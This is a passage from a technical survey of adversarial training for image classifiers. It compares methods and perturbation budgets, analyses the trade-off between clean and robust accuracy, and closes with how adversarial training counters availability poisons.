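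They link the problem to perturbations that are fixed, fairly large and lacking in variety. This is consistent with the sweep, where MultiGrad still worked at 12/255 but had no robustness left at 16/255. A longer single step can skip over more of the curved loss surface.

SORA varies the perturbations and shortens them when the loss surface curves. During each update it compares the gradient before the perturbation with the gradient after it. If the surface is nearly flat or evenly sloped, the two point the same way. In one FGSM run on CIFAR-10, their agreement began to drop at about batch 3,775, some 50 batches before accuracy against FGSM and PGD visibly separated. SORA keeps a running measure of agreement, v, and sets the largest step for the next batch to

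$$\alpha^*=\min\left(\alpha_{\max},\ \frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\right)$$

when v is below 1, and to the cap α_max otherwise. Here α₀ is a constant, which the researchers set to 0.02 on a colour scale from 0 to 1. At a budget of 8/255 the cap is 16/255. If v is 0.9, the formula gives a value above the cap, so SORA uses 16/255. If v falls to 0.5, the largest step shrinks to about 10/255. Both gradients are already part of single-step training, so the adjustment costs almost nothing.

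A perturbation budget that is safe for fast adversarial training on one dataset can cause a collapse on another. At 8/255, N-FGSM is stable on CIFAR-10, but on PathMNIST, a set of small images of colorectal tissue, it kept only 1.9% accuracy against AutoAttack. SORA kept 35.5% on PathMNIST, where it had to shorten its steps repeatedly, whereas on CIFAR-10 it used the largest permitted step almost throughout. Training with 10-step PGD reached 50.7% on PathMNIST, so avoiding the collapse did not recover all the robustness of multi-step training, though PGD's clean accuracy was 7 points lower than SORA's.

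When multi-step training starts with a large budget, the training loss can also stop improving very early. Addepalli and colleagues attribute this finding to Shaeiri and colleagues, whose remedy, extended adversarial training, first trains at 8/255 and then fine-tunes at 16/255 for five passes through the data.

Friendly adversarial training weakens the attack instead. It stops PGD once the network has misclassified the perturbed image a set number of times, and raises that number as training goes on. The network therefore trains on many images that only just cross its decision boundary. When Addepalli and colleagues used this method at 16/255, clean accuracy was 75.3%, about 10 points higher than with standard PGD training.

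### Too few useful examples

Robust classifiers also need more training data than ordinary ones. Lee and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues that shows this for two Gaussian classes, where a single labelled example can be enough to train an accurate ordinary classifier. *Robust Alignment* derives a gap between standard and robust generalisation on the order of √d/log d, where d is the number of features. It then proves that on the order of √d unlabelled examples can close the gap.

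Experiments by Lee and colleagues suggest one reason why real images are in short supply, which is that images useful for ordinary training can be almost useless for adversarial training. They trained networks on only the 10,000 easiest or only the 10,000 hardest images in CIFAR-10. Ordinary training reached 78.5% clean accuracy with the easy images and 77.6% with the hard ones. Adversarial training at 8/255 reached 61.6% clean accuracy and 39.6% robust accuracy with the easy images, but only 19.9% and 8.7% with the hard ones. Random guessing among the ten classes would get 10%.

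When the budget grew to 8/255, test accuracy fell more steeply as the network memorised hard images late in training. Lee and colleagues did not test larger budgets, but their explanation gives no reason to think the effect would stop there.

Removing hard images is a poor way to raise clean accuracy. When Lee and colleagues deleted the 10,000 hardest images from the full training set, robust accuracy rose from 51.8% to 53.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 87.2% to 84.7%. Deleting the 10,000 easiest images left clean accuracy unchanged and lowered robust accuracy to 49.7%. The hard images evidently contain information that helps the model classify clean inputs but stops helping under attack.

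Label smoothing is a gentler alternative to deleting hard images. It trains the network to have slightly less than full confidence in the given label. Smoothing the labels of only the hard images raised robust accuracy about as much as deleting those images did, and reduced clean accuracy less. Lee and colleagues' own method smooths each label in proportion to the image's difficulty, because the best cut-off between hard and easy images varies with the dataset and the budget.

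### Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training

Addepalli and colleagues designed Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training (OA-AT) for budgets at which some perturbations change the label. On CIFAR-10, they mainly use a final budget of 16/255. The method builds on TRADES, which trains the network to be accurate on clean images and to give similar predictions for clean and perturbed ones. It also uses adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which briefly shifts the weights in a direction that increases the loss before each update, so that training favours solutions where small weight changes have little effect.

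The perturbation budget stays at a quarter of its final value for the first quarter of training, then rises linearly. With a final budget of 16/255 and 110 passes through the data, it is 4/255 until about pass 27 and reaches 12/255 at about pass 82. The small initial budget builds robustness quickly, and the gradual rise keeps training stable.

Below 12/255, OA-AT treats all perturbations as label-preserving. It runs PGD and penalises any difference between the network's predictions for the clean and the perturbed image. Above 12/255, it alternates between two kinds of training step, one for perturbations that may change the label and one for perturbations that should not.

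For the potentially label-changing kind, OA-AT first runs PGD at a reference budget at least as large as the final one. It then cuts the perturbation back to the current budget and trains on the resulting image. The target for this image is a mixture of two predictions:

$$\text{target}=\alpha f(x)+(1-\alpha)f(x+\hat\delta)$$

Here f(x) is the network's prediction for the clean image, δ̂ is the perturbation at the reference budget, and α is the weight of the clean prediction. Suppose the network gives the clean image a 90% probability of being a frog and 5% of being a deer, and gives the heavily perturbed version 30% and 65%. If α is 0.8, the target is 78% frog and 17% deer. This target still favours "frog", but it gives "deer" more probability than the clean prediction does because the perturbation has made the image more like a deer.

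This step uses the network's own prediction in place of human judgement, since nobody can label every perturbed image during training. This is plausible because attacks on a robust network tend to produce images that resemble the predicted class, but it is only an approximation, and any error in that prediction would carry over into the training target. OA-AT raises α during training, which gives the clean prediction more weight as the budget grows.

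The other kind of step needs strong perturbations that preserve the label. Attacks that use no gradients can find them, but they take 5,000 to 10,000 queries per image, which is far too slow for training. OA-AT instead changes what PGD maximises:

$$\text{classification loss}-\lambda\cdot\text{LPIPS}(x,x+\delta)$$

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) estimates how different two images look to people by comparing a neural network's internal responses to them. Subtracting it penalises perturbations that visibly change the image, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The training target is then the clean prediction. Addepalli and colleagues found that the usual LPIPS network could not distinguish perturbations that preserve the label from those that change it, but an adversarially trained one could. They therefore compute LPIPS with a running average of the network they are training,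 so they need no separate model.

OA-AT was compared with other methods on CIFAR-10 using ResNet-18 classifiers. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, robust accuracy was measured mainly with two gradient-free attacks, Square and RayS, because these tend to preserve an image's true label.

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 8/255 | Square and RayS at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD training | 79.4% | 48.7% | 25.4% |
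| Friendly adversarial training | 84.4% | 48.1% | 23.2% |
| Extended adversarial training with AWP | 80.2% | 49.7% | 27.0% |
| AWP | 80.5% | 49.9% | 27.2% |
| OA-AT | 80.2% | 50.9% | 29.6% |

The researchers tuned the competing methods to reach about 80% clean accuracy where they could, so OA-AT's advantage is in robustness. Its robust accuracy is 1 point higher than AWP's at 8/255 and 2.4 points higher at 16/255. On the larger WideResNet-34-10, clean accuracy was again almost equal (85.3% for OA-AT and 85.4% for AWP), and the robustness gains were 1.9 and 4.4 points. OA-AT took about as long to train as AWP. The larger network still classified only 35.3% of images correctly under attack at 16/255.

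Addepalli and colleagues also measured clean accuracy with parts of the method removed. With ResNet-18, it was 80.2% for the full method, 78.5% without the perceptual penalty, 79.3% without the mixed target and 77.2% without either. Together, the two components therefore add 3 points of clean accuracy, but they lower accuracy against a strong gradient attack at 16/255 from 24.9% to 22.7%. Part of this drop may be harmless, since gradient attacks on robust networks often change an image's true label, but accuracy against the Square attack was also slightly lower with both components than with neither.

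The version without either component still had much higher clean accuracy than the 71.6% that AWP reached when trained directly at 16/255. The rising budget and the other training refinements probably account for much of the difference. A defender who needs a large budget may therefore benefit from raising it gradually during training, even without the rest of the method.

### More data and larger networks

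Most other work on the trade-off uses the standard benchmark budgets, where training larger networks on more images has been the most reliable way to improve robust accuracy. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers add artificial ones from generative models.

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how far this approach can go. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights at 8/255, on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss:

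$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. E is the loss that remains however large both become. Poorer generated images raise B and E, so adding more of them helps less and the loss levels off at a higher value. When the images are good, increasing the network and the dataset at about the same rate makes the most efficient use of extra computation.

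Guided by these results, the researchers trained their best network on 300 million generated images. It reached 74% accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255, up from the previous record of 71%. Their formula predicts that even with unlimited data of perfect quality, robust accuracy would level off near 90%, which is about their estimate for people. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors. This estimate assumes current methods are scaled up, and better training algorithms could lower it.

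The results of such improvements appear on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of models tested with AutoAttack. Bunzel analysed 186 of its models, published up to 2024. The most robust one for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is a MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% robust accuracy. On ImageNet at 4/255, a MeanSparse version of Swin-L, a large transformer network, has 78.8% clean accuracy and 62.1% robust accuracy. The best ordinary classifiers in Bunzel's comparison have clean accuracies of 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet.

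Clean and robust accuracy tend to rise together across models trained for the same budget. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the ten most robust models average 93.7% clean accuracy, compared with 87.5% for all 98 models. On ImageNet, the averages are 77.9% for the top ten and 73.1% overall. Better data, networks and training methods can therefore improve both clean and robust accuracy, even though raising the budget with everything else fixed lowers clean accuracy.

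Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design, to separate the effect of robustness from differences between networks. The average loss of clean accuracy was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 at the same budget and 8.5 on ImageNet at 4/255. For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, it was 3.5 points. The CIFAR-100 average is 14.0 if only exact matches are included. Adversarial training itself probably lowers clean accuracy by more than these averages, because many of the robust models had extra training data that the matched ordinary models lacked.

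The much larger drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 suggests that the number of classes matters. Some of the dataset's 100 classes are very similar, so a perturbation of 8/255 can more easily move an image from one to another.

Combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one can recover clean accuracy. Among Bunzel's entries for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, MixedNUTS, which uses this method, has the smallest gap to the best ordinary model. Its clean accuracy is 95.2%, 4.3 points lower than that model's.

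These results do not show how much extra data or larger networks would help at 16/255, because Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their formula only to training at 8/255. At a larger budget, more perturbed images would no longer match their labels, and generating more images would not correct this.

### Recent methods at ordinary budgets

In experiments on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, *Robust Alignment* (April 2026) identified correctly classified images that an attack of only 0.8/255 could push across the network's decision boundary. It then limited the training perturbations of these images to 0.8/255, or left the images unperturbed, and kept the full budget for the rest. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and the small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations of the other images instead made the network much less robust.

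This suggests that some of the loss in clean accuracy does not make the network more robust. Fully perturbing borderline images complicates the decision boundary but does not seem to improve robustness to new attacks. The result partly agrees with Lee and colleagues' work on hard images, although the two groups select different images. Lee and colleagues' experience with deletion also shows why perturbing hard images less may be better than discarding them.

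The full method also makes two altered copies of an image, for instance by cropping or flipping it, attacks both and blends the results. A further training term pushes the network's prediction for the blend to match the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked copies. This is meant to make the network's internal representation change gradually as an image changes, as long as its final answer stays the same. *Robust Alignment* reports a better trade-off than four standard methods and 14 more recent ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

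In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) train two copies of the same network, one on clean images and the other on attacked images, so that neither has to meet two conflicting objectives at once. Each copy can have its own learning rate and other settings. After every update, a third set of weights moves slightly towards a weighted average of the two copies. Once the copies have learned enough to be useful, the algorithm periodically replaces the weights of both with this third set to keep them from drifting too far apart.

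The finished model is the averaged network, which is no larger than an ordinary one. Wang and colleagues prove that the average has a lower expected error if the separate copies are well trained, and they report a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than existing methods. Another version adds a third copy trained for ℓ2 attacks, because training against ℓ∞ attacks alone often gives weaker protection against ℓ2 attacks.

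Sparse fine-tuning starts from a network that already classifies clean images well and changes only a small fraction of its weights. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) found in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* that adversarial training at 8/255 acts mainly on a small part of the network. In ViT-B, a transformer with 85 million weights, the 5% of weights with the largest gradients accounted for 68% of the total gradient. Setting these weights to zero in a trained network reduced robust accuracy from 43.6% to 3.7%, while setting a random 5% to zero reduced it only to 39.5%.

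The method, SAFT, identifies these weights in one pass through the data and then updates only them. In most tests, the network retained less clean accuracy than with full adversarial training, even though the other weights kept their original values. On CIFAR-10, ViT-B's clean accuracy was 96.3% before adversarial training, 85.0% after full adversarial training and 82.6% after SAFT. Its robust accuracy against AutoAttack was almost the same with both methods, at 41.2% for full training and 41.6% for SAFT. With SAFT, a smaller transformer's clean accuracy was 5 points lower than with full training, and its robust accuracy was about 2 points lower.

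When Wang and colleagues combined SAFT with TRADES, it reached 87.0% accuracy on clean images, compared with 86.2% for full training. It also outperformed LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices instead of the original weights, on both clean and robust accuracy in most tests. Its main practical benefit is lower memory use. Peak use on ViT-B fell from 6.6 to 5.6 gibibytes, while training time stayed the same.

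## Choosing a budget when the attacker's budget is unknown

When the test-time budget is unknown, the best training budget depends on the resulting model's accuracy on clean inputs and under attacks of each size, how often each case occurs, and how harmful the errors are. Comparing training budgets therefore requires attacking each model at budgets other than the one it was trained with, which the sweep by Teymourian and colleagues apparently did not do.

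Addepalli and colleagues published such a comparison in 2022. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with four methods at 8/255 and at 16/255, and attacked every classifier at both budgets. GAMA is a strong attack that uses gradients, and Square is the gradient-free attack from AutoAttack.

| Method | Training budget | Clean accuracy | GAMA at 8/255 | GAMA at 16/255 | Square at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
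| PGD training | 8/255 | 81.12% | 49.03% | 15.77% | 26.47% |
| PGD training | 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.66% | 26.73% | 32.25% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 8/255 | 84.36% | 48.41% | 15.18% | 25.07% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 16/255 | 75.27% | 47.68% | 22.93% | 29.47% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53% | 49.63% | 19.27% | 27.82% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30% | 35.64% | 10.10% | 18.87% |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.47% | 50.06% | 19.66% | 28.51% |
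| AWP | 16/255 | 71.63% | 40.85% | 15.92% | 24.16% |

With TRADES and AWP, training at 16/255 gives worse results than training at 8/255 in every column, even against attacks of 16/255. A larger training budget therefore does not always improve robustness, and 8/255 is the better choice for a defender using either method, whatever the attacker's budget. With PGD training and friendly adversarial training, choosing between the two budgets involves a trade-off.

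### Expected accuracy

Let p₀ be the share of inputs that arrive clean, p₈ the share with an attack of 8/255 and p₁₆ the share with an attack of 16/255. Raising the PGD training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 loses 16.19 points on clean inputs and 2.37 points against the smaller attack, and gains 10.96 points against the larger one. The larger budget has the higher expected accuracy only if

$$10.96\,p_{16} > 16.19\,p_0 + 2.37\,p_8$$

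If an attack is certain, the larger budget is better only when p₁₆ exceeds about 18%. If half the inputs are clean, the larger budget is not better however the remaining inputs are divided, because the left side is at most 5.5 and the right side is at least 8.1. Even if every attacker uses 16/255, the larger budget has lower expected accuracy once more than 40% of inputs are clean.

Friendly adversarial training loses less clean accuracy, which makes the larger budget easier to justify. When an attack is certain, p₁₆ only has to exceed 9%, and when all attacks are at 16/255, up to 46% of inputs can be clean. Using the Square results for PGD training makes the larger budget harder to justify. The gain at 16/255 shrinks to 5.78 points, and the two thresholds become 29% and 26%. The Square figures may be the better guide, because gradient attacks of this size on robust networks sometimes change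 an image's true label.

The inequality gives all errors equal weight. If all attacks are at 16/255, the larger budget is then better once 60% of inputs are attacked. If an error on an attacked input is ten times as harmful as an error on a clean one, that figure falls to 13%.

### The largest regret

A defender with no basis for assigning probabilities can instead minimise the largest regret. Regret is how far the chosen model's accuracy falls below that of the best available model in the same situation. PGD training at 8/255 has a largest regret of 10.96 points, under attacks of 16/255. Training at 16/255 has a largest regret of 16.19 points, on clean inputs, so this rule also selects 8/255.

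The rule selects a budget of 16/255 if errors under attacks of that size do more than about 1.5 times as much harm as errors on clean inputs. It also selects 16/255 if the defender is sure that every input is attacked, because the largest regret of the 16/255 model is then only 2.37 points.

Of the eight models in the table, AWP at 8/255 has the lowest worst-case regret, at 7.07 points, followed by TRADES at 8/255 with 7.46. A better training method can therefore reduce the harm from wrongly guessing the attacker's budget.

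These calculations use results for one dataset and two budgets, so a defender should repeat them with measurements from the actual task. They also assume that the attacker's budget does not depend on the defender's choice, but an attacker who knows the training budget has an incentive to exceed it if possible.

### Training and testing at different budgets

*Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2018) reports an exception to Hou and Liu's observation that models tend to do best against attacks of their own training budget. At each training step, its method moves the image towards its most likely wrong class with a single gradient step and shifts some of the label's probability to other classes. Wang and Zhang trained CIFAR-10 networks at budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 levels and attacked all of them at 8. Training at 4 gave the best robust accuracy, reaching 57.6% against their 200-step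 attack, compared with 51.7% for training at 8. Clean accuracy was also higher with training at 4, at 93.0% compared with 90.8%.

However, the method deliberately makes gradients small, which can hinder gradient attacks without removing the adversarial examples. Wang and Zhang report that single-step training with 12 or 16 levels causes gradient masking, in which the loss surface becomes too jagged for an attack to follow. They tested the networks with gradient attacks and with adversarial examples made on other networks, two years before AutoAttack was released. The advantage of 4 over 8 may therefore partly reflect weak testing.

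In *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, Kinfu and Vidal (2022) used UCF101, a collection of 13,320 videos showing 101 kinds of action. The table gives accuracy at each test-time budget, with budgets measured in levels out of 255.

| Training budget | Clean | 4 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70.1% | 40.5% | 19.9% | 12.8% | 10.4% |
| 8 | 64.1% | 39.9% | 23.3% | 13.6% | 10.6% |
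| 12 | 34.3% | 24.8% | 17.8% | 13.5% | 12.1% |

Training at a budget of 12 is no better than training at 8, even against attacks of 12, and it lowers clean accuracy by 30 points. Among these three models, the one trained at 4 has the smallest worst-case regret, at 3.4 points.

PGD step size mattered as much as the budget. All three models in the table were trained with steps equal to their full budget. At a training budget of 8, reducing the step size to 1.8, which produced the strongest attacks, lowered clean accuracy from 64.1% to 28.8% and robust accuracy at 8 from 23.3% to 13.9%. The poor results at a budget of 12 may therefore come partly from the settings of the training attack.

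Testing at a single budget can hide large differences between defences. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) used MNIST to compare adversarial training to a penalty that needs no input gradients. At test-time budgets up to 0.02, the defended models differed by at most 14 test images, but at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15, multi-step adversarial training was 35 points ahead.

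### Sudden losses beyond the training budget

In *Blind Adversarial Training*, Xie, Xiang and colleagues (2020) trained a network with PGD on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. With a training budget of 0.1, the network's clean accuracy was 85.7%. Its accuracy against PGD attacks was 81.7% at an attack budget of 0.05 and 74.6% at 0.1, but only 7.5% at 0.2.

*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) defines an input's margin as the length of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong. Robust accuracy at a given budget is the share of test inputs whose margin exceeds that budget, so this drop on Fashion-MNIST means that about two-thirds of the test images had margins between 0.1 and 0.2, at least as measured with PGD.

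Adversarial training encourages this clustering because its objective does little to move a decision boundary that already lies outside the training budget. Ding and colleagues prove that training raises only a lower bound on an example's margin if the budget is smaller than that margin, and only an upper bound if the budget is larger, so the margin itself need not grow in either case.

Robustness falls more gradually on CIFAR-10. Addepalli and colleagues report that a model trained with PGD at 8/255 loses 32 points of accuracy between clean inputs and attacks of 8/255, and another 33 points between 8/255 and 16/255. Many images already have margins smaller than the training budget, so the margins do not cluster just above it.

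The attacker's knowledge of the model also matters. *RobustBlack* (2024) tested adversarially trained models against black-box attacks, which cannot use the model's internal details. Robustness did not collapse when the attacks had much larger budgets, and only one attack, TREMBA, succeeded more than 30% of the time at extremely large budgets.

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports that training against an attacker with a budget of 1 also helped against budgets of 3 and 5. The attacker falsifies the rewards from which a system learns to choose actions. Because this setting is quite different, the result is only weak evidence about image classifiers.

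### Training over a range of budgets

A defender can train on several budgets instead of one. If p describes how likely each budget is, the objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim p}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

Kinfu and Vidal sampled training budgets of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 levels. Every ten passes through the data, they set each budget's probability in proportion to the network's current loss at that budget, so the network trained more often on the attacks it handled worst. Compared with training at a fixed budget of 8, this raised accuracy against attacks of 12 levels from 13.6% to 18.7%, but lowered clean accuracy from 64.1% to 54.5%.

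Raising the budget steadily from 0 to 12 during training worked better. Clean accuracy was 61.1%, and accuracy was 29.2% against attacks with a budget of 8 and 21.0% against attacks with a budget of 12. The order mattered, because lowering the budget from 12 to 0 gave only 11.5% and 6.6% against the same attacks. The defender still has to choose the maximum budget and how fast to reach it.

In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) also let the budget grow within a range and trained on the first adversarial example the search found. They measured perturbations by how much brightness moves between pixels and how far. A budget of 0.1 allows an attacker to move 10% of an image's total brightness by one pixel. Against such attacks on CIFAR-10, their training raised accuracy from 3% for an ordinary network to 76%, but lowered clean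 accuracy from 94.7% to 80.7%. They did not compare this with training at a fixed budget, so the benefit of the range itself is unknown.

Xie and colleagues derive the range from the network. Their method uses DeepFool, an attack that looks for the shortest perturbation across the decision boundary. The method shortens any perturbation longer than the current average to that average, then multiplies all of them by 0.9, a factor the defender chooses, to keep the training examples from crossing the boundary.

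The evaluation averages a model's accuracy over all attack budgets from zero to some maximum, which assumes that every budget in that range is equally likely. On Fashion-MNIST, the new method averaged 73.9% against DeepFool, compared with 69.3% for PGD training at 0.1, and its clean accuracy was 3 points higher. But against PGD attacks of 0.1, it reached only 42.3%, 32 points less than PGD training. The average also favours the new method because it is measured with DeepFool, the same attack the method uses in training.

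Xie and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 are less reliable. An ordinary network kept 39.5% accuracy against their PGD attack with a budget of 0.03, which is nearly 8/255. In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) measured only 0.02% accuracy for an ordinary network at 8/255, so Xie and colleagues' attack was probably too weak to rank defences on this dataset.

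### A separate budget for each image

Balaji and colleagues store a separate budget for each training image, because some images change class at smaller budgets than others, and update it on every pass through the data. If the stored budget is 6 levels and the increment is 1, the algorithm first runs PGD at 7. If the network still classifies the image correctly, the new value is 7. Otherwise the algorithm runs PGD at 6, and the new value is 6 if the network is correct and 5 if it is not. It then averages the new value with the stored one to avoid abrupt changes.

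On CIFAR-10, training starts with about ten passes at a uniform budget, because an untrained network would fail on every example and all the budgets would shrink. With ResNet-18, the method raised clean accuracy from 83.2% to 87.3%, while accuracy against a 1,000-step PGD attack at 8/255 fell from 42.4% to 41.2%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by 8.8 points and robust accuracy fell by 2.8 points.

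The ImageNet experiment is more informative when the attacker's budget is unknown, because it covers several test-time budgets. Balaji and colleagues compared their method with training at a fixed budget of 16/255 on ResNet-50, using attacks that aim for a randomly chosen wrong class. These are easier to resist than attacks that can aim for any wrong class.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
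|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 16/255 | 51.0% | 50.9% | 49.1% | 44.7% | 35.8% |
| Separate budget for each image | 62.7% | 61.5% | 54.6% | 39.9% | 22.7% |

Separate budgets give higher accuracy on clean inputs and against the two smaller attacks, but lower accuracy against the two larger ones. If all five cases are equally likely, their expected accuracy is 2 points higher. Minimising the largest regret narrowly favours the fixed budget (11.7 points compared with 13.1). Separate budgets therefore change the trade-off, but choosing a budget still requires considering the attacker.

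Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, the method of Ding and colleagues, uses each image's current margin as its budget. It minimises

$$\sum_{i\ \text{correct}}\max(0,\ d_{\max}-d_i)+\beta\sum_{j\ \text{wrong}}L_j$$

where dᵢ is the margin of a correctly classified image, Lⱼ is the ordinary loss on a misclassified one, and β balances the two sums. Finding the exact margin is impractical, so the algorithm runs PGD at an initial budget and then searches along the resulting direction for the point where the prediction changes. It trains on the image at that point, because lowering the loss there pushes the boundary away.

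On MNIST and CIFAR-10, MMA training matched both the best fixed-budget models in different scenarios and ensembles of models with different budgets. Ding and colleagues found the method insensitive to its settings, but the defender still has to choose d_max, the largest margin that training aims for.

Customised adversarial training, from *CAT* (2020), also adjusts the labels. It smooths each label by cεᵢ, where εᵢ is the image's own budget and c is a constant, so images with larger budgets receive less certain labels. *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* (2024) applies the method to radio signals. It sets εᵢ to the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, up to a cap. The defender has to choose c and the cap.

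All these methods infer an image's budget from the network's mistakes. A small budget may mean that the image is ambiguous, or only that the network has not yet learned to classify it robustly. In the second case, Balaji and colleagues' method weakens the training attack on the images where the network most needs more training. They found that images with small budgets often looked ambiguous, and the 2026 experiments in *Robust Alignment* support smaller perturbations for borderline images. However, neither result rules out that some images get small budgets only because the network has not yet learned them.

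### Adjusting the model after training

In *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), the defender postpones part of the decision until the model is in use. The network receives a number λ between 0 and 1 along with each image, and its training loss is

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{clean}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{adversarial}}$$

During training, the algorithm draws a new λ for each image from 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1. Small extra networks convert λ into numbers that rescale and shift the main network's internal features. Clean and perturbed images produce different feature statistics, so the main network normalises its features with one set of statistics when λ is 0 and another otherwise. Without this separation, it tended to fit only one kind of image.

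On SVHN, a single network ranged from 94.4% clean and 62.2% robust accuracy to 97.1% clean and 37.3% robust accuracy as the user changed λ. The most robust setting has higher expected accuracy than the least robust one once attackers perturb about 10% of inputs. The perturbation budget stays at 8/255 throughout, so λ changes the weight given to robustness but not the size of attack the model can resist.

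Kundu, Sundaresan and colleagues (2023) made this approach more efficient in *Sparse Mixture Once-for-All Adversarial Training for Efficient In-Situ Trade-off*. Their network, SMART, uses half of the weights in its later layers for clean images and another, partly overlapping half for attacked images. Like FLOAT, an earlier adjustable method, it also adds random noise to the weights for attacked images. The table compares the two ends of the range on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy first and robust accuracy at 8/255 second. Size is relative to an ordinary ResNet-34.

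| Method | Clean end | Robust end | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained networks | 94.8% / 0.8% | 87.4% / 55.7% | at least 2 |
| Once-for-All | 92.8% / 21.7% | 88.2% / 53.7% | 1.47 |
| FLOAT | 95.2% / 22.0% | 89.0% / 56.3% | 1 |
| SMART | 95.3% / 19.4% | 89.0% / 57.8% | 0.54 |

Kundu and colleagues tested SMART only with PGD and FGSM, gradient attacks that random noise can disrupt, so small differences in robust accuracy mean little. An adjustable model is most useful when the defender can tell that the threat has changed. Wang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that becomes more cautious in unfamiliar surroundings. If an attack comes without warning, the model will still be on the setting the user chose for normal conditions.

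### A probability distribution over attackers

Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks A Bayesian Approach*, represent uncertainty about the attacker by simulating many possible attackers when they train an image classifier. They draw the size of each attacker's gradient steps from a Gamma distribution or a rescaled Beta distribution, and the number of steps from a Poisson distribution. They prefer the Beta distribution because it excludes step sizes too small or too large to be useful. They also add random noise to each step to represent uncertainty about how the attacker searches.

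They tested the method on MNIST, using a small network with one hidden layer of 50 units. The resulting network was more robust than one trained with ordinary adversarial training over a range of FGSM and PGD strengths. The training loss also penalised differences between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images, so the improvement may not come entirely from the distribution over attackers.

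In a second experiment, an ordinary classifier used 76 yes-or-no features to sort software into harmless programs and three kinds of malware. Its accuracy fell from 68% to 52% when an attacker could change one feature. The Bayesian method simulates how different attackers would alter different programs, and uses the results to infer what the original program probably looked like. It raised accuracy to 66%. A simpler version, which treated every program one change away from the observed one as an equally likely original, left accuracy at 52%.

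Gallego and colleagues centred the distributions on the simulated attacker's true values, so the defender's assumptions in this experiment were unusually accurate. The result therefore measures the benefit of roughly correct beliefs. A defender who knows little about the attacker still has to choose a distribution, and one centred on the wrong attack strength could lead to the same errors as a badly chosen fixed budget.

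## How adversarial training disarms availability poisons

The training budget also affects clean accuracy when someone has poisoned the training data. Availability poisons can reduce an ordinary classifier's accuracy to chance, and adversarial training usually recovers most of the loss, often with a budget smaller than the poison's. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) still lists adversarial training among the methods that can undo such poisons.

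### What the poisons teach an ordinary classifier

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) used a model trained on clean images to craft error-maximising perturbations for CIFAR-10. They ran 250 steps of PGD on each image with a poison budget of 8/255 and kept the correct labels. A ResNet-18 reached 94.6% clean accuracy when trained on the original images, but only 6.3%, which is worse than guessing, when trained on the perturbed ones. Random noise of the same size lowered accuracy only to 90.5%.

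Accuracy can fall below chance because the network learns wrong associations from the perturbed images. Suppose PGD alters a photograph of a dog until the crafting model classifies it as a cat. The photograph now contains weak features typical of cats, but its label is still "dog". A network trained on many such photographs learns that these features indicate dogs, and then misclassifies ordinary photographs of cats.

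Fowl and colleagues tested this explanation by pushing all the images of each class towards the same wrong class. The trained networks confused exactly the classes that the perturbations had linked. In another test, they replaced each label with the class that the crafting model assigned to the perturbed image, and clean accuracy rose from 6.3% to 75.7%. A defender cannot use this correction because it requires the crafting model.

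Pushing each class towards a single wrong class matters most when there are many classes. On ImageNet, ordinary error-maximising perturbations of 8/255 lowered a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 66.6% to 36.6%, while the version with a single target for each class lowered it to 1.5%. Fowl and colleagues suggest that the ordinary version pushes images into only a few classes, which makes the added features less useful for telling labels apart.

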